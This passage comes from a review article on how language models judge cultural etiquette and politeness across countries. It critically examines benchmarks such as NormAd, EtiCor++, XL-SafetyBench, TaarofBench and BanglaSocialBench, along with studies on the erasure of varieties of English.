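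The small American shift could also have other causes. The researchers measured each country's shift on that country's own records. If situations based on American norms already contain hints of America, the name adds less information, whatever the model's default. A familiar name might also move the model's state less than a rare one does. Inserting all 75 names into the same situations would help separate the first explanation from a true default. The choice of layer matters less, since the correlation was positive at most of the layers sampled. It turned negative in part of Gemma, though, and the researchers have no explanation for that.

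### Describing a custom without naming the country

CultureLens includes prompts that state a true local norm but name no country, as a user who already knows the custom might. When the norm agreed with a model's default advice, the model followed it in at least 93% of non-Anglophone records. When the norm differed from that default, Llama followed it in only 61.2% of non-Anglophone records, Gemma in 64.9% and Qwen in 66.6%. Adding the country's name raised these figures to between 88% and 92%.

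One prompt stated that most people point at things with their chin, which is the documented custom in Samoa. Gemma called it a trick question and answered that people point with a finger. When the prompt mentioned Samoa, Gemma recommended pointing with the chin. Qwen described a Saudi palm-down gesture for calling someone over as generally incorrect or even rude, but endorsed it when the prompt named Saudi Arabia.

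Arif and colleagues read 22 answers from each model that set a norm aside, and found that the models did so in different ways. Qwen most often rejected the norm, while Llama most often gave its usual advice without commenting on the norm. Gemma tended to acknowledge the norm and then play it down as a traditional view to weigh against modern practice or personal preference. Llama's approach may be the hardest for a user to notice, because nothing in the answer shows that the model has disregarded part of the question.

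Some of this resistance is reasonable, because the prompts presented each custom as if it held for people in general, and not everyone points with their chin. A user would be more likely to write "where I live" or "in my family", but the study didn't test whether such phrases would work as well as a country's name. The models also resisted unusual Anglophone customs, but less often, following them in 76% to 77% of cases when no country was named. Naming the country effectively reduces resistance to real customs, but it also makes Llama and Gemma more likely to accept false ones.

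### Why multiple choice flatters models

When the country was named, the models picked the right multiple-choice option in 75.6% to 87.3% of records, but their free advice was aligned in only 58.2% to 74.5%. The format also affects how large the Anglophone default appears. With no cultural information, the models scored 21.8 to 26.3 points higher on Anglophone countries than on others in free advice. In multiple choice, that gap was 7.9 points for Llama and 11.2 for Qwen, while Gemma scored 1.4 points higher on the other countries, so a study that used only multiple choice would have found no Anglophone default in Gemma.

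One reason is that the options state the custom, so the model only has to recognise it, whereas in free advice it also has to bring up the right subject. Arif and colleagues read 60 partially aligned answers from prompts that named the country. In 36, the advice was accurate about the country but left out the behaviour in question, as in the Hungarian example. Another 14 mentioned the behaviour only as one possibility among several.

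Guessing also raises multiple-choice scores. Suppose a model identifies the custom in some cases and picks at random in the rest. Llama's accuracy of 75.6% would then mean that it identified 51.2% of the customs and got half of the others right by chance. The same calculation gives 67.4% for Gemma and 74.6% for Qwen. The free advice from Llama, Gemma and Qwen was aligned in 58.2%, 63.2% and 74.5% of records, respectively, so guessing alone could produce roughly the observed gap between multiple-choice scores and free advice. The models don't pick at random, since they chose correctly in at least 69.9% of cases even without a country. That result also suggests that something other than information about the country, such as the wording of the options, helps them choose.

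The size of the gap is uncertain because the two formats differed in other ways. The multiple-choice instructions told the models to think about the relevant cultural norms before answering. The free format had no such instructions, so a model could treat the question as one about ordinary good manners. The judges of the free advice were also stricter than the three people who checked 65 of the answers, some more than once. The people agreed with each judge about 86% of the time, but they labelled 59% of the answers aligned, while the judges labelled about 49% aligned. If people would rate all the free advice about ten points higher, the gap between choosing and advising would shrink by half or more. The evidence is strong that multiple-choice scores overstate how good the advice is, but weaker that the models have a lot of knowledge they fail to use.

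Other benchmarks also show that models do worse on cultural questions without answer options. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) tested models on 296 questions about the Igbo people of southern Nigeria, first with four options and then, for a sample of the questions, with none. With English prompts, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B chose the right option 99.0% of the time. But when the models had to answer in their own words, human judges' scores showed that most of them severely lacked cultural knowledge, even in English. The open questions required models to explain the cultural reasoning in two to four sentences, which is harder than saying what to do, so the contrast exaggerates the problem for everyday advice. *MyCulture* (2025), a benchmark on Malaysia, found that accuracy fell by more than 17% without fixed options.

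### Knowing a taboo and respecting it

A model can also identify a rule correctly when asked about it and still help a user break it. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models*, collected 2,021 taboos from 77 countries and territories. One is against giving a man in China a green hat, which implies that his partner has been unfaithful. The researchers tested each taboo with two types of question. In the knowledge question, they asked directly whether the act, such as giving the hat, is acceptable. In the trap question, they asked for help with the act, such as choosing a stylish green hat for a Chinese friend, without mentioning the taboo.

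In English, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini recognised but failed to respect 68.2% of the taboos, and recognised and respected only 27.2%. For Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, the figures were 63.2% and 28.9%. These failures differ from the default in CultureLens because the trap questions made the country clear, and the models' answers to the direct questions suggest that they often recognised the custom.

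The percentages are a poor guide to how often this happens in ordinary use. He and colleagues instructed their annotators to delete trap questions that failed to make a model break the taboo, which inflates the failure rate. The model that judged the answers also counted a response as a violation if it avoided the harmful request but didn't point out the taboo. The measure of knowledge seems generous too, because by that measure GPT-4o mini recognised about 95% of the taboos, although it answered only 76% of the individual knowledge questions correctly. The study does show that a direct question can bring out knowledge that a request for help does not, but the gap may be much narrower than 68% suggests.

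A similar failure occurs with units of measurement. In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) gave models conversations with varying amounts of information about the user's background. The models could infer where the user was likely to be from and recall which units people use there, but they often didn't use those units in their answers. They did better when the prompt explicitly told them to take the steps in order. For a question about manners, the steps would be to infer which country the user is asking about, recall the custom there, and then give advice.

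## For which regions do models judge etiquette well or badly?

Whether a model can recall a custom depends partly on the country the custom comes from. Four benchmarks published since 2023 report results by region or country. They mostly show models doing better on the West, or on English-speaking countries in particular, but they disagree about where models do worst. Some of their scores measure something other than knowledge of manners.

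The oldest study, *EtiCor* (Dwivedi, Lavania and Modi, 2023), collected statements about etiquette from five regions of the world and used them to test Falcon-40B, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Delphi, a system built for moral and social judgments. The models mostly failed to understand etiquette from outside the West. All three are long out of date, so the finding is now mainly of historical interest and needs checking against later models.

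### A story about eating with the left hand

NormAd, the benchmark by Rao and colleagues, consists of 2,633 very short stories based on the Cultural Atlas. Each ends with a question about whether a character's behaviour was acceptable, and the model answers yes, no or neither. In one story, Sarah eats with her left hand. The story doesn't mention a country, but the prompt adds one of three kinds of context. The table shows what each kind requires of the model and how people and the three best models did.

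| Context added to the story | What the model has to work out | Best models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| "India" | That Indians avoid eating with the left hand | 51–56% | Not tested |
| "India" and "hygiene in dining" | Which Indian custom serves that value | 59–63% | 91.6% |
| "Avoid eating with your left hand" | Whether Sarah broke the rule | 71.3–87.6% | 95.6% |

GPT-4 scored 87.6%, but it had an advantage, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge. A version of GPT-4 wrote the stories, and GPT-4 then filtered out those that didn't fit their rules. The best model from another developer, Mistral 7B, scored 81.8%.

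The people also had an advantage in the middle row. Graduate students from India, China and South Korea each judged 12 stories about their own country, while the models had to cover 75 countries. The 91.6% shows how well people judge stories about their own country, and few could match it across all 75. The bottom row is a fairer comparison, because someone who has read the rule doesn't need to know the country.

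Naming the country helped surprisingly little. Averaged over the three kinds of answer, GPT-4 was right 44% of the time with no context, 49% with the country, and 87% with the rule.

The "neither" stories explain part of this. In one, set in Mexico, a friend turns up unexpectedly while Alex is having lunch, and Alex offers to share. The right answer is "neither" because the story is paired with a rule about complimenting the food, which has nothing to do with what happens. But "yes" is a sensible reply from a model that is given only the country and not the rule. "Neither" stories make up 815 of the 2,633, so a model that never gave that answer could score 69% at most, even with accurate information about every custom in the Atlas.

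It is reasonable to expect the answer "neither" only when the prompt states the rule. With the rule stated, people got 98% of the stories whose correct answer is "neither" right, while five of the best models averaged 42%. Rao and colleagues suggest that the models are overconfident and inclined to agree. The models also did better on stories in which someone follows a custom than on those in which someone breaks it, so a traveller who describes a mistake and asks whether it was all right may get false reassurance.

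### English-speaking and African-Islamic countries

Rao and colleagues grouped the 75 countries by the zones of the Inglehart–Welzel map. The stronger models judged etiquette better for English-speaking countries than for African-Islamic ones such as Saudi Arabia. The weaker models did about equally badly everywhere, so the gap between regions grew as models improved. The researchers suspect that larger models and better training mainly improve how models use Western cues.

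The gap also appeared when the prompt included the rule. Missing knowledge can't explain that, since the models only had to compare the story with the rule. The models may have given less weight to unfamiliar rules, as the models in CultureLens did when a stated custom conflicted with their usual advice. Or the stories from African-Islamic countries may have been harder to judge for other reasons, such as more complicated rules.

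The size of the gap is uncertain because the English-speaking zone has only 209 stories, against 687 for the African-Islamic zone. A model's accuracy on 209 stories has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so a small difference between the zones could be due to chance. But the gap appears in several of the better models, which is stronger evidence than any one model's result.

Across all countries, models did worst on gifts and best on eating. Customs about gifts often specify a number, a color or a way of presenting the gift. In one story, the rule is to give an odd number of flowers but never 13, and Anna brings 11 roses. GPT-3.5 judged this unacceptable even when given the rule, so the mistake didn't come from not knowing the country's customs. In another story, Chris cleans his plate where guests should leave a little food. GPT-3.5 got this wrong when given only the value behind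 the custom but right when given the rule, which looks more like a gap in knowledge.

Rao and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B, and versions of Llama 1, Llama 2 and OLMo, all of which have since been replaced by newer models. When the prompt named the country, the newer models in CultureLens still gave better advice for Anglophone countries, but that study also took its customs from the Cultural Atlas.

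### Which region a model names

*EtiCor++* (Dwivedi, Singh and Modi, 2025) expanded the 2023 collection to 47,720 English statements. Each belongs to one of five regions: East Asia (including Southeast Asia), the Indian subcontinent, Latin America, the Middle East and Africa, or North America and Europe (including Australia, New Zealand and Russia). In one test, the model reads a statement such as "A small burp signifies satisfaction" and picks the region it comes from.

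The researchers defined two measures of bias towards a region:

Preference Score = statements for which the model names the region ÷ all statements

Bias For Region Score = statements from other regions for which the model names the region ÷ all statements from other regions

Suppose a model sorts 100 statements, 40 from region X and 60 from region Y. It answers "X" for 30 of the 40 statements from X and for 15 of the 60 from Y. The Preference Score for X is 45 ÷ 100, or 45%. Since X supplied 40% of the statements, the model named it 5 percentage points too often. The Bias For Region Score for X is 15 ÷ 60, or 25%.

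The published Bias For Region Scores don't follow this definition. For each model, the five regions' scores add up to about 100%, which would happen if each score were the region's share of the model's wrong answers. In the example, the model answered "X" in 15 of its 25 mistakes, so the score would be 60% instead of 25%. A model that was almost always right could still get a high score this way if its few mistakes favored one region.

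The paper reports how far each Preference Score exceeds the expected level, but these excesses aren't comparable across all five models. The paper describes the expected level as the region's share of the whole collection, which is true only for the three open models, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Phi-3.5. For GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, the expected level is 20%, correctly, because the researchers saved money by showing these two models 200 statements from each region. Naming India 5 points too often is a much larger bias if India supplied 9% of the statements than if it supplied 20%.

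Dividing each Preference Score by the region's share of the statements puts all five models on one scale. In the table, 1 means the model named the region as often as it should have, and 2 means twice as often.

| Region | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 | Llama 3.1 | Gemma 2 | Phi-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America and Europe | 1.53 | 2.41 | 0.89 | 1.13 | 1.23 |
| Indian subcontinent | 0.32 | 0.38 | 1.59 | 3.03 | 2.27 |
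| East Asia | 1.13 | 0.84 | 1.47 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Latin America | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Middle East and Africa | 1.40 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.58 |

The table only partly supports Dwivedi and colleagues' conclusion that models favor the West and neglect regions with less text online. Gemini named North America and Europe far too often, but Gemma named India about three times as often as it should have, and Llama named both India and East Asia too often. Llama's largest excess in percentage points was 10, for East Asia. The only pattern all five models share is that they named Latin America too rarely. When they misplaced a Latin American custom, they most often assigned it to North America and Europe. This mistake is understandable, since in the researchers' own comparison, Latin America's customs were most similar to those of North America and Europe.

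The wrong answers show much the same pattern. Gemini chose North America and Europe in 65% of its wrong answers, and Phi did so in 57%. The published figures for GPT-4o are 38.1% for North America and Europe and 35.8% for the Middle East and Africa, but the paper's breakdown of errors by region implies that these two are swapped. If so, GPT-4o's most frequent wrong answer was the Middle East and Africa.

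The baseline for the open models may also be slightly off, because the researchers say they left out statements that hold in every region when they calculated their measures. These make up 41% of the statements for North America and Europe, compared with 19% to 27% for other regions. Without them, the North America and Europe region's share of the collection falls from 26.5% to 21.8%, and its ratio rises from 0.89 to 1.09 for Llama, and to about 1.4 for Gemma and 1.5 for Phi. India still has the highest ratio in all three models.

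A bigger problem is the question the models had to answer. Its choices were "East Asia", "India", "Middle East", "South America" and "Europe". The right answer for a custom from the United States was therefore "Europe", and for one from southern Africa it was "Middle East". The collection also includes behaviour that a region considers unacceptable, such as "Women and men generally eat together" for the Middle East and Africa. A model that answers "Europe" here has arguably judged both regions correctly, but the answer counts as a mistake because the measure covers all statements.

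The Preference Score is closer to a measure of which regions a model mentions than of how accurately it judges their etiquette. A model could name Europe whenever a custom seems ordinary and still know little about Europe, so even a perfect version of this test would not show where models give good advice.

### Scores below chance

*EtiCor++* includes a more direct test, in which the model judges whether a behaviour is acceptable in a given region. The average accuracy of the five models ranged from 40.0% to 43.9%. Accuracy varied little between regions, from 41% to 44% for GPT-4o (highest for India) and from 38% to 44% for Gemini (highest for North America and Europe). Dwivedi and colleagues take the generally higher scores for North America and Europe as a sign of bias in the training data.

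But the question has only two answers, so random guessing would get about half right. If all five models do worse than that in nearly every region, the result needs an explanation, and the paper's appendix doesn't give one. The appendix does report that the researchers excluded cases in which a model declined to answer. Llama declined about 2,000 times, too few to make much difference.

The published F1 scores offer a clue. F1 combines two things: how many of the statements that the model called acceptable really were, and how many of the acceptable statements it found. It normally can't be worked out from accuracy alone. But if no unacceptable statement ever counts as correctly judged, the two are linked:

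F1 = 2 × accuracy ÷ (1 + accuracy)

GPT-4o's accuracy on India was 0.44, so the formula gives an F1 of 0.88 ÷ 1.44, or 0.61, which matches the published score. The formula also matches GPT-4o's and Gemini's scores in every other region to within about 0.01. Yet the paper's examples include unacceptable statements that the models judged correctly. For instance, all five models rejected a statement that people in East Asia should always touch someone's head.

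The most likely explanation is that a scoring error gave models no credit for recognising unacceptable behaviour. If so, a region's score depends heavily on how many of its statements describe acceptable behaviour, and the small differences between regions are weak evidence of what the models know.

The researchers also had models write customs for each region and measured how well the results agreed with one another. Llama scored 0.84 for India and 0.41 for North America and Europe, while GPT-4o scored 0.60 and 0.26. These scores reverse the usual ranking, but they measure consistency rather than accuracy, so a model that repeated a single cliché about India would get a perfect score. Llama's texts may have come close to that at times, since "traditional" and "spicy" were among the adjectives that set its Indian customs apart, while "smart" and "egalitarian" were among those for Europe.

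### Ten countries and ten recent models

*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of the four benchmarks, tests whether models notice an etiquette problem without being told that etiquette is the subject. In its requests, the user is about to offend someone without knowing it. For example, many people in Türkiye consider it disrespectful to throw away bread. The user asks for help with a larger task and mentions a plan to throw out bread as one detail among many. The model passes if its reply addresses the problem, even briefly.

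The benchmark has 100 such requests for each of ten countries, written in that country's main language. The table shows how often the ten models tested noticed the problem.

| Country | Average of ten models | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 69.5% | 90.0% | 87.0% |
| South Korea | 59.8% | 89.0% | 88.0% |
| Indonesia | 52.9% | 82.0% | 76.0% |
| Germany | 51.6% | 70.7% | 71.0% |
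| Japan | 51.5% | 81.0% | 71.0% |
| Spain | 47.2% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| France | 46.1% | 67.0% | 72.0% |
| United Arab Emirates | 44.1% | 81.0% | 77.0% |
| Türkiye | 38.5% | 64.0% | 54.0% |
| India | 37.7% | 63.0% | 58.0% |

Eight of the ten models did best on the United States, and the other two did best on South Korea. Among the remaining countries, Western ones didn't consistently rank higher. On average, the models did better on Indonesia than on Germany, Spain or France. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, did better on the United Arab Emirates than on any of those three European countries.

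Language accounts for little of the difference in scores between countries. Each country's requests were in a different language, so India's low score could reflect the models' weak Hindi. But when Choi and colleagues repeated the test in English for seven of the countries, the scores for India, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye rose by only 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points, while the average gap between the United States and India was 32 points.

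The results also complicate the finding that the gap grows as models improve. Llama 4 Maverick detected few problems in any country, so its score for the United States was only 22 points above its score for its worst country. The gap was 43 points for Qwen 3.5, which did moderately well overall, but 27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap may widen while models learn the customs of well-documented countries, then narrow once they have little left to learn about those countries. If so, the older models in NormAd were in the widening phase. But ten models from different developers aren't enough to establish this pattern, and even the best model missed more than a third of the problems in India.

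Differences between countries in the middle of the table mean little. The 100 requests for each country cover only 20 customs, with five requests per custom. If a model notices a custom in either all five requests or none, its score is effectively based on 20 questions, and the margin of error is up to about 22 points. If the five requests are independent, the margin is about 10 points. Five of the 20 customs also go beyond etiquette into law, such as restrictions on photography or insults to a monarch.

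Gifts were again a weak point, and all ten models did worst in the category that combines them with symbolic taboos, such as unlucky numbers. They detected 31.5% of these problems on average, compared with 51% to 56% in the other five categories. In France, for example, chrysanthemums signify death, so they make a poor thank-you present. Choi and colleagues suggest that such symbolism is rarely stated explicitly in English text, whereas laws and forms of address appear in official documents and etiquette guides.

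Models often miss etiquette problems for reasons other than ignorance. They noticed the problem 83.2% of the time in short requests that contained little else, but only 49.9% of the time when it was buried in a larger task. GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 did about equally well on the short requests, at 85% and 84%, but on the longer ones GPT-5.4 noticed 64% and Grok only 25%. The two sets of requests also differ in length and framing, so hiding the problem may not explain the whole gap. Even so, a low score for a country can't be taken as a measure of how little the models know about it.

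### Whose account of each country?

All of these results depend on someone's description of what is polite in each place. NormAd relies on the Cultural Atlas, a guide meant to teach Australians about other cultures. Its editors interview members of each community, and community experts, religious leaders and academics check the results. But a guide for outsiders naturally concentrates on what they would get wrong, so it is more likely to mention that guests in Egypt leave a little food on the plate than that they thank the cook.

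NormAd takes this selection further, because Rao and colleagues told GPT-4 to write rules about actions that are appropriate in the country "but inappropriate in other cultures". Customs that Egypt shares with Australia were therefore unlikely to be included. A model that applied Australian manners everywhere would do badly on the Egyptian stories, though it would make fewer mistakes in everyday life in Cairo, where many manners are the same as in Sydney. The test is good at finding customs that models don't know, but it is a poor measure of how often an Egyptian user gets bad advice, and it probably exaggerates the gap between Egypt and Australia.

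Hardly anyone from the countries concerned checked the stories. Workers from the United States, Mexico and India reviewed 300 of them, but mainly to see whether they matched the text of the Atlas, which can catch copying mistakes but not errors in the Atlas itself. The only locals who tested the labels were the students from India, China and South Korea. They mostly agreed with the labels, but the South Koreans matched only 60% of those for unacceptable behaviour, and the Indians 75% of those for acceptable behaviour. With 12 stories per country, these figures could easily be due to chance, and it remains unclear how often local people disagree with the Atlas.

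*EtiCor++* relies more on secondhand accounts. Dwivedi and colleagues collected its statements from English-language travel sites, government pages about culture, magazine articles and tweets. Much of this is advice from foreigners to other foreigners. Models are trained on the same kind of websites, so a model may score well because it has seen similar advice, even if that advice is wrong.

Its regions are also so large that many customs vary within them. The collection labels public displays of affection between men and women as acceptable in "East Asia", a region that stretches from Japan to Indonesia. For the Middle East and Africa, the researchers left out practices specific to certain religious and tribal groups to keep the region consistent, and say they had too little data to treat Africa separately. A model's score for this region is therefore almost no evidence of how well it judges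 etiquette in Nigeria or Kenya.

Choi and colleagues relied more on local people. Two native speakers per country, who had each lived there for at least 15 years, reviewed every custom and request. But they chose from a list that an OpenAI model had compiled from web searches. They could reject customs that nobody observes any more, but they never saw customs the model had missed. This probably makes the test too easy, especially for countries that the web covers poorly. Each country's two speakers also agreed only moderately on how offensive each breach would be. All the speakers had university degrees, and half had co-written the paper.

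Claude Opus 4.6, which came second on the test, also wrote the requests. Gemini 3 Flash, which took the test too, checked whether the requests hid the problem well enough. It is hard to tell whether these roles raised or lowered the two models' scores, but they are a reason to be cautious about small differences between models.

All four benchmarks also assume a single right answer for each country or region, although people within a country often disagree.

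### Results that hold across sources

The finding that models do better on the United States is fairly secure. It appears in XL-SafetyBench, which has no connection to the Cultural Atlas and tested much newer models than NormAd did. NormAd and CultureLens agree about English-speaking countries, but their agreement is weaker evidence because any slant in the Atlas would affect both. XL-SafetyBench can't show whether the advantage extends to other English-speaking countries, since the United States is the only one it includes.

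Models handle etiquette from some non-Western countries, such as South Korea and Indonesia, at least as well as etiquette from Western Europe, but they do worse with others, such as India and Türkiye. South Korea scored higher than Germany, France and Spain in XL-SafetyBench, and in the 90-society survey the models captured more of what is distinctive about Asian norms than about Western ones. These results weaken the broader claim from 2023 that models fail on etiquette from outside the West.

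The evidence that models have difficulty with gift etiquette is stronger. Two teams found this using different customs, different tasks and models about two years apart. It is also plausible because someone can have good general manners without knowing which flowers to bring or how many.

There is hardly any evidence on how well models judge etiquette in Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa. XL-SafetyBench includes no country from either region. NormAd covers some, but its results for the African-Islamic zone combine African countries with Muslim countries elsewhere. EtiCor++ adds only that models seldom associate Latin American customs with Latin America.

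## How do models handle politeness that differs from American directness?

At the end of a taxi ride in Iran, the driver may tell the passenger, "Be my guest this time." The offer is a courtesy, and he still expects to be paid. A passenger who knows the custom insists on paying instead of taking the offer literally, thanking him and getting out.

Taarof is a Persian system of ritual politeness in which people make offers they may not mean and refuse things they may want. Trentham (2021), in *What is Taarof*, compares it to the argument over who pays the bill in some Western countries. Guests turn down food at first, and *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (2026) describes the exchange as having three rounds. An employee whose boss offers coffee should decline before accepting, but a chief executive whose employee has brought a traditional tea for everyone should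 accept right away, because refusing could seem disrespectful.

### How models reply when taarof is expected

*We Politely Insist* (Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) tested models on TaarofBench, a set of 450 role-play scenarios. The model plays someone in Iran, such as a passenger, and answers the other person's opening line in its own words. Taarof is expected in about 70% of the scenarios and out of place in the rest. GPT-4 judged whether each reply followed the researchers' sources on Persian etiquette, and it agreed with human judgments on 94% of 50 sampled replies.

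The five models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and Dorna, a version of that Llama model trained further on Persian text. The researchers also gave 30 of the scenarios to 33 people: 11 native Persian speakers, 11 heritage speakers (who typically learn a language from their family while growing up abroad), and 11 people who were not Iranian.

| | Correct when taarof is expected | Correct when taarof is out of place |
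|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| The five models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The models' high scores in the right-hand column are weak evidence that they can identify when Iranians drop taarof, because a model with no information about taarof would also accept the tea. Together, the two columns suggest that the models mostly reply as they would for any other country. The non-Iranian participants' scores show much the same pattern. Some of them avoided the Persian response because it would have felt rude or insincere to them. One wrote "Excuse me? I said no!" when playing a guest whose host kept insisting.

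Even native speakers departed from the documented norm in nearly a fifth of their replies, so a perfect score isn't a realistic target. The human averages are also rough because each group had only 11 people. Most of the 450 scenarios are variations that GPT-4 made by changing surface details, so the test covers far fewer than 450 distinct situations.

Sadr and colleagues describe the models' behaviour as Western-style directness. The test shows that the models often fail to perform taarof, but it can't show whether they follow American manners in particular, since people in many countries would take the driver at his word.

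The models did best on gifts, which is surprising because gifts were a weak point in two of the etiquette benchmarks. The difference is probably that those benchmarks often tested which gift to bring, whereas here the model mainly has to decline a present before accepting it. Sadr and colleagues point out that Chinese, Japanese and Arab etiquette share this custom, so it may have appeared more often in the models' training data. Requests and compliments were hardest. For example, a guest who wants more chicken should hesitate to ask for it, and a footballer praised for the winning goal should play it down.

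Some replies were correct for bad reasons. In 110 pairs of scenarios that differed only in the gender of the person speaking to the model, GPT-4o was right 43.6% of the time when the speaker was a woman and 30.9% when the speaker was a man. Claude showed a similar gap. When a female colleague offered to share her lunch, GPT-4o declined because, it said, men and women shouldn't share food in Iran. Declining is the expected first move, but the reason should have been reluctance to impose, whatever the colleague's gender. Sadr and colleagues note that Iranians may use more taarof with women, but that wouldn't justify GPT-4o's explanation.

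All five models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, still cites the taarof results as a clear demonstration that models default to Anglophone directness.

### Prompting in Persian and training on taarof

Translating the scenarios into Persian helped all the models, especially the larger ones, even though the English versions already stated that the conversation took place in Iran. On scenarios where taarof is expected, DeepSeek V3's score rose from 36.6% to 68.6%. GPT-4o gained 33.1 percentage points, Claude 25.2, Llama 12.8 and Dorna 11.0. The larger models had therefore learned a good deal about taarof that they didn't use when prompted in English.

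Naming Iran had much less effect. When the researchers removed the country from the English prompts, the three larger models' scores hardly changed, though Llama lost 11.7 points and Dorna 4.5. In CultureLens, by contrast, naming the country improved all three models' advice considerably. The tasks may explain the difference, since a model may be more likely to take customs into account when asked for advice than when replying to an offer of coffee. The studies also used different models, so this remains a guess.

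Examples and further training also helped. On 105 scenarios set aside for testing, Llama was right in 37.2% of those where taarof is expected. With 12 worked examples in the prompt, it was right in 57.6%. Training it on examples of suitable replies raised the figure to 59.0%, and direct preference optimisation raised it to 79.5%, close to the native speakers' score.

After preference optimisation, Llama also became more accurate where taarof is out of place, going from 63.0% to 70.4%, so it had not simply learned to refuse everything. But the percentages imply that the test had only 27 such scenarios, which makes the increase two more correct replies. GPT-4 also wrote some of the training replies and judged the results, so Llama may partly have learned to produce replies that GPT-4 rates as good taarof.

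It is unclear whether such training would help with any other custom. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) criticizes TaarofBench for covering only one very particular kind of interaction in one culture, when people assessing a model's cultural fit want to know about much more.

### Why a polite reply can still be wrong

Developers can check large numbers of replies with a politeness classifier, a program that sorts text by how polite it sounds. Sadr and colleagues ran Llama 3's replies through Intel's Polite Guard classifier. It labelled 84.5% of them polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% met Iranian expectations. At least 42.8% of the replies were therefore labelled polite or somewhat polite but did not meet those expectations.

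One such reply was to a colleague who offered some of his lunch. The model thanked him, said it would love to try some and asked what he had. The classifier detects this kind of friendly, grateful wording. But the colleague expected a refusal first, so accepting was a mistake however it was worded. A somewhat cooler "No, I couldn't" would have been better.

The classifier also receives only the reply. "I'd love some" is wrong for an employee whose boss offers coffee but right for a chief executive whose employee brings tea. To judge the reply, a classifier would need information about the country, the speakers' relationship and what was just offered. A developer who rewarded a model for a high general politeness score could make it more gracious without improving its use of taarof.

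### Too much formality in Bangla

Bangla, the main language of Bangladesh, has three words for "you". Speakers use *apni* for elders, authority figures and strangers, *tumi* for peers and familiar people, and *tui* for close friends, siblings and children. They have to choose one, while an English speaker can simply be pleasant in general. An aunt who called her small niece *apni* would sound as if she were talking to a stranger.

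*BanglaSocialBench* (Sijan, Rifat and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,719 Bangla questions about forms of address, kinship and social customs. Native speakers who had lived in Bangladesh all their lives wrote the questions. Accuracy on forms of address ranged from 46.2% for the small Llama 3 model to 81.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

When they chose the wrong pronoun, most models were far more often too formal than too informal. DeepSeek V3.1 and the smaller Gemma 3 model often picked *apni* where Bangladeshis would prefer *tumi* or *tui*. The errors were concentrated in informal settings and in older people's speech to younger people, largely because overusing *apni* can't cause a mistake where *apni* is correct. The models also seemed to treat the choice as more clear-cut than it is. The annotators accepted two pronouns in 157 questions, but five of the six models whose probabilities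 the researchers could inspect typically put nearly all the probability on one.

Sijan and colleagues suspect that the models learned mostly from formal or translated Bangla, in which family talk is rare. Another possibility is that the models lean toward respect because too much respect usually offends less than too much familiarity. The researchers didn't test either explanation.

Models also confused kinship terms. Hindus in Bangladesh traditionally call a father's sister *pishi*, while Muslims call her *fupu*. Models sometimes used one community's word for a member of the other, even when the question stated the person's religion. In 11 of the 12 models, the mistakes were mostly in one direction, by 51 to 5 in DeepSeek V3.1. The paper's main text describes these as Muslim terms in Hindu contexts, but the caption to the detailed results defines the larger group of errors as Hindu terms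 in Muslim contexts. It is therefore unclear which community the errors affect more.

The best models did well on questions about social customs, with Claude Sonnet 4 answering 86.7% correctly. Some of these customs resemble taarof. In Bangladesh, for example, a guest may politely decline food, and the host should insist. But the questions were multiple choice, which inflates models' scores, and some of the wrong options were absurd, such as telling a spouse that one's anger has reached eight out of ten.

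Models were too direct in Persian and too formal in Bangla, so they don't simply default to American bluntness and informality. *Do Large Language Models Understand Double Mismatches?* (2026) found something like the Bangla pattern in Persian too, where a model handled a grammatical form that shows respect but not the one that shows respect and intimacy together. One conjecture is that models have learned the courtesy that suits strangers, which is respectful and grateful and takes words at face value. That would explain why they have trouble both with close relatives and with offers made only out of politeness.

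### Rewriting Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English

People also use models to polish their writing, and a model can replace the writer's form of politeness with another. An Indian office worker might write, "Kindly do the needful & revert back at the earliest." A model turns this into a request to please complete the task and respond promptly. The request is the same, but in Indian English "kindly" expresses respect for rank in a way that "please" doesn't.

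Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026), in *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, call this "cultural ghosting": a model removes the features that mark a variety of English while keeping the meaning. They compiled 108 such markers from Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English and measured how many disappeared:

erasure rate = (markers in the original − markers in the rewritten text) ÷ markers in the original

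The erasure rate is the share of a text's markers that a model removes when rewriting it, so an email that keeps one of its three markers has a rate of 67%. Five small open models rewrote 1,490 texts under three instructions, producing 22,350 outputs with an average erasure rate of 10.26%. When the instruction was to make the text more professional and grammatically correct, the rate ranged from 3.5% for Qwen3-8B to 20.5% for Mistral-7B.

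By the paper's own count, the models erased 53.1% of all the markers under the "professional" instruction, although the average of 10.26% seems to imply that nine in ten survive. The figures probably differ because most of the texts contained no markers. The whole collection, which included 539 American texts for comparison, had only 624 markers. Navneet and colleagues say they left unmarked texts out of the average, but their statistics cover all 1,490 texts. If they counted each unmarked text as zero erasure, that would have greatly lowered the average, and the 53.1% is the better guide to what happens to a marker when someone asks for a professional tone.

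The models erased 71.5% of politeness markers such as "kindly" and "respected sir", compared with 56.3% of grammatical markers such as "discuss about" and 37.1% of distinctive vocabulary. For example, they changed "respected sir" to "Hello".

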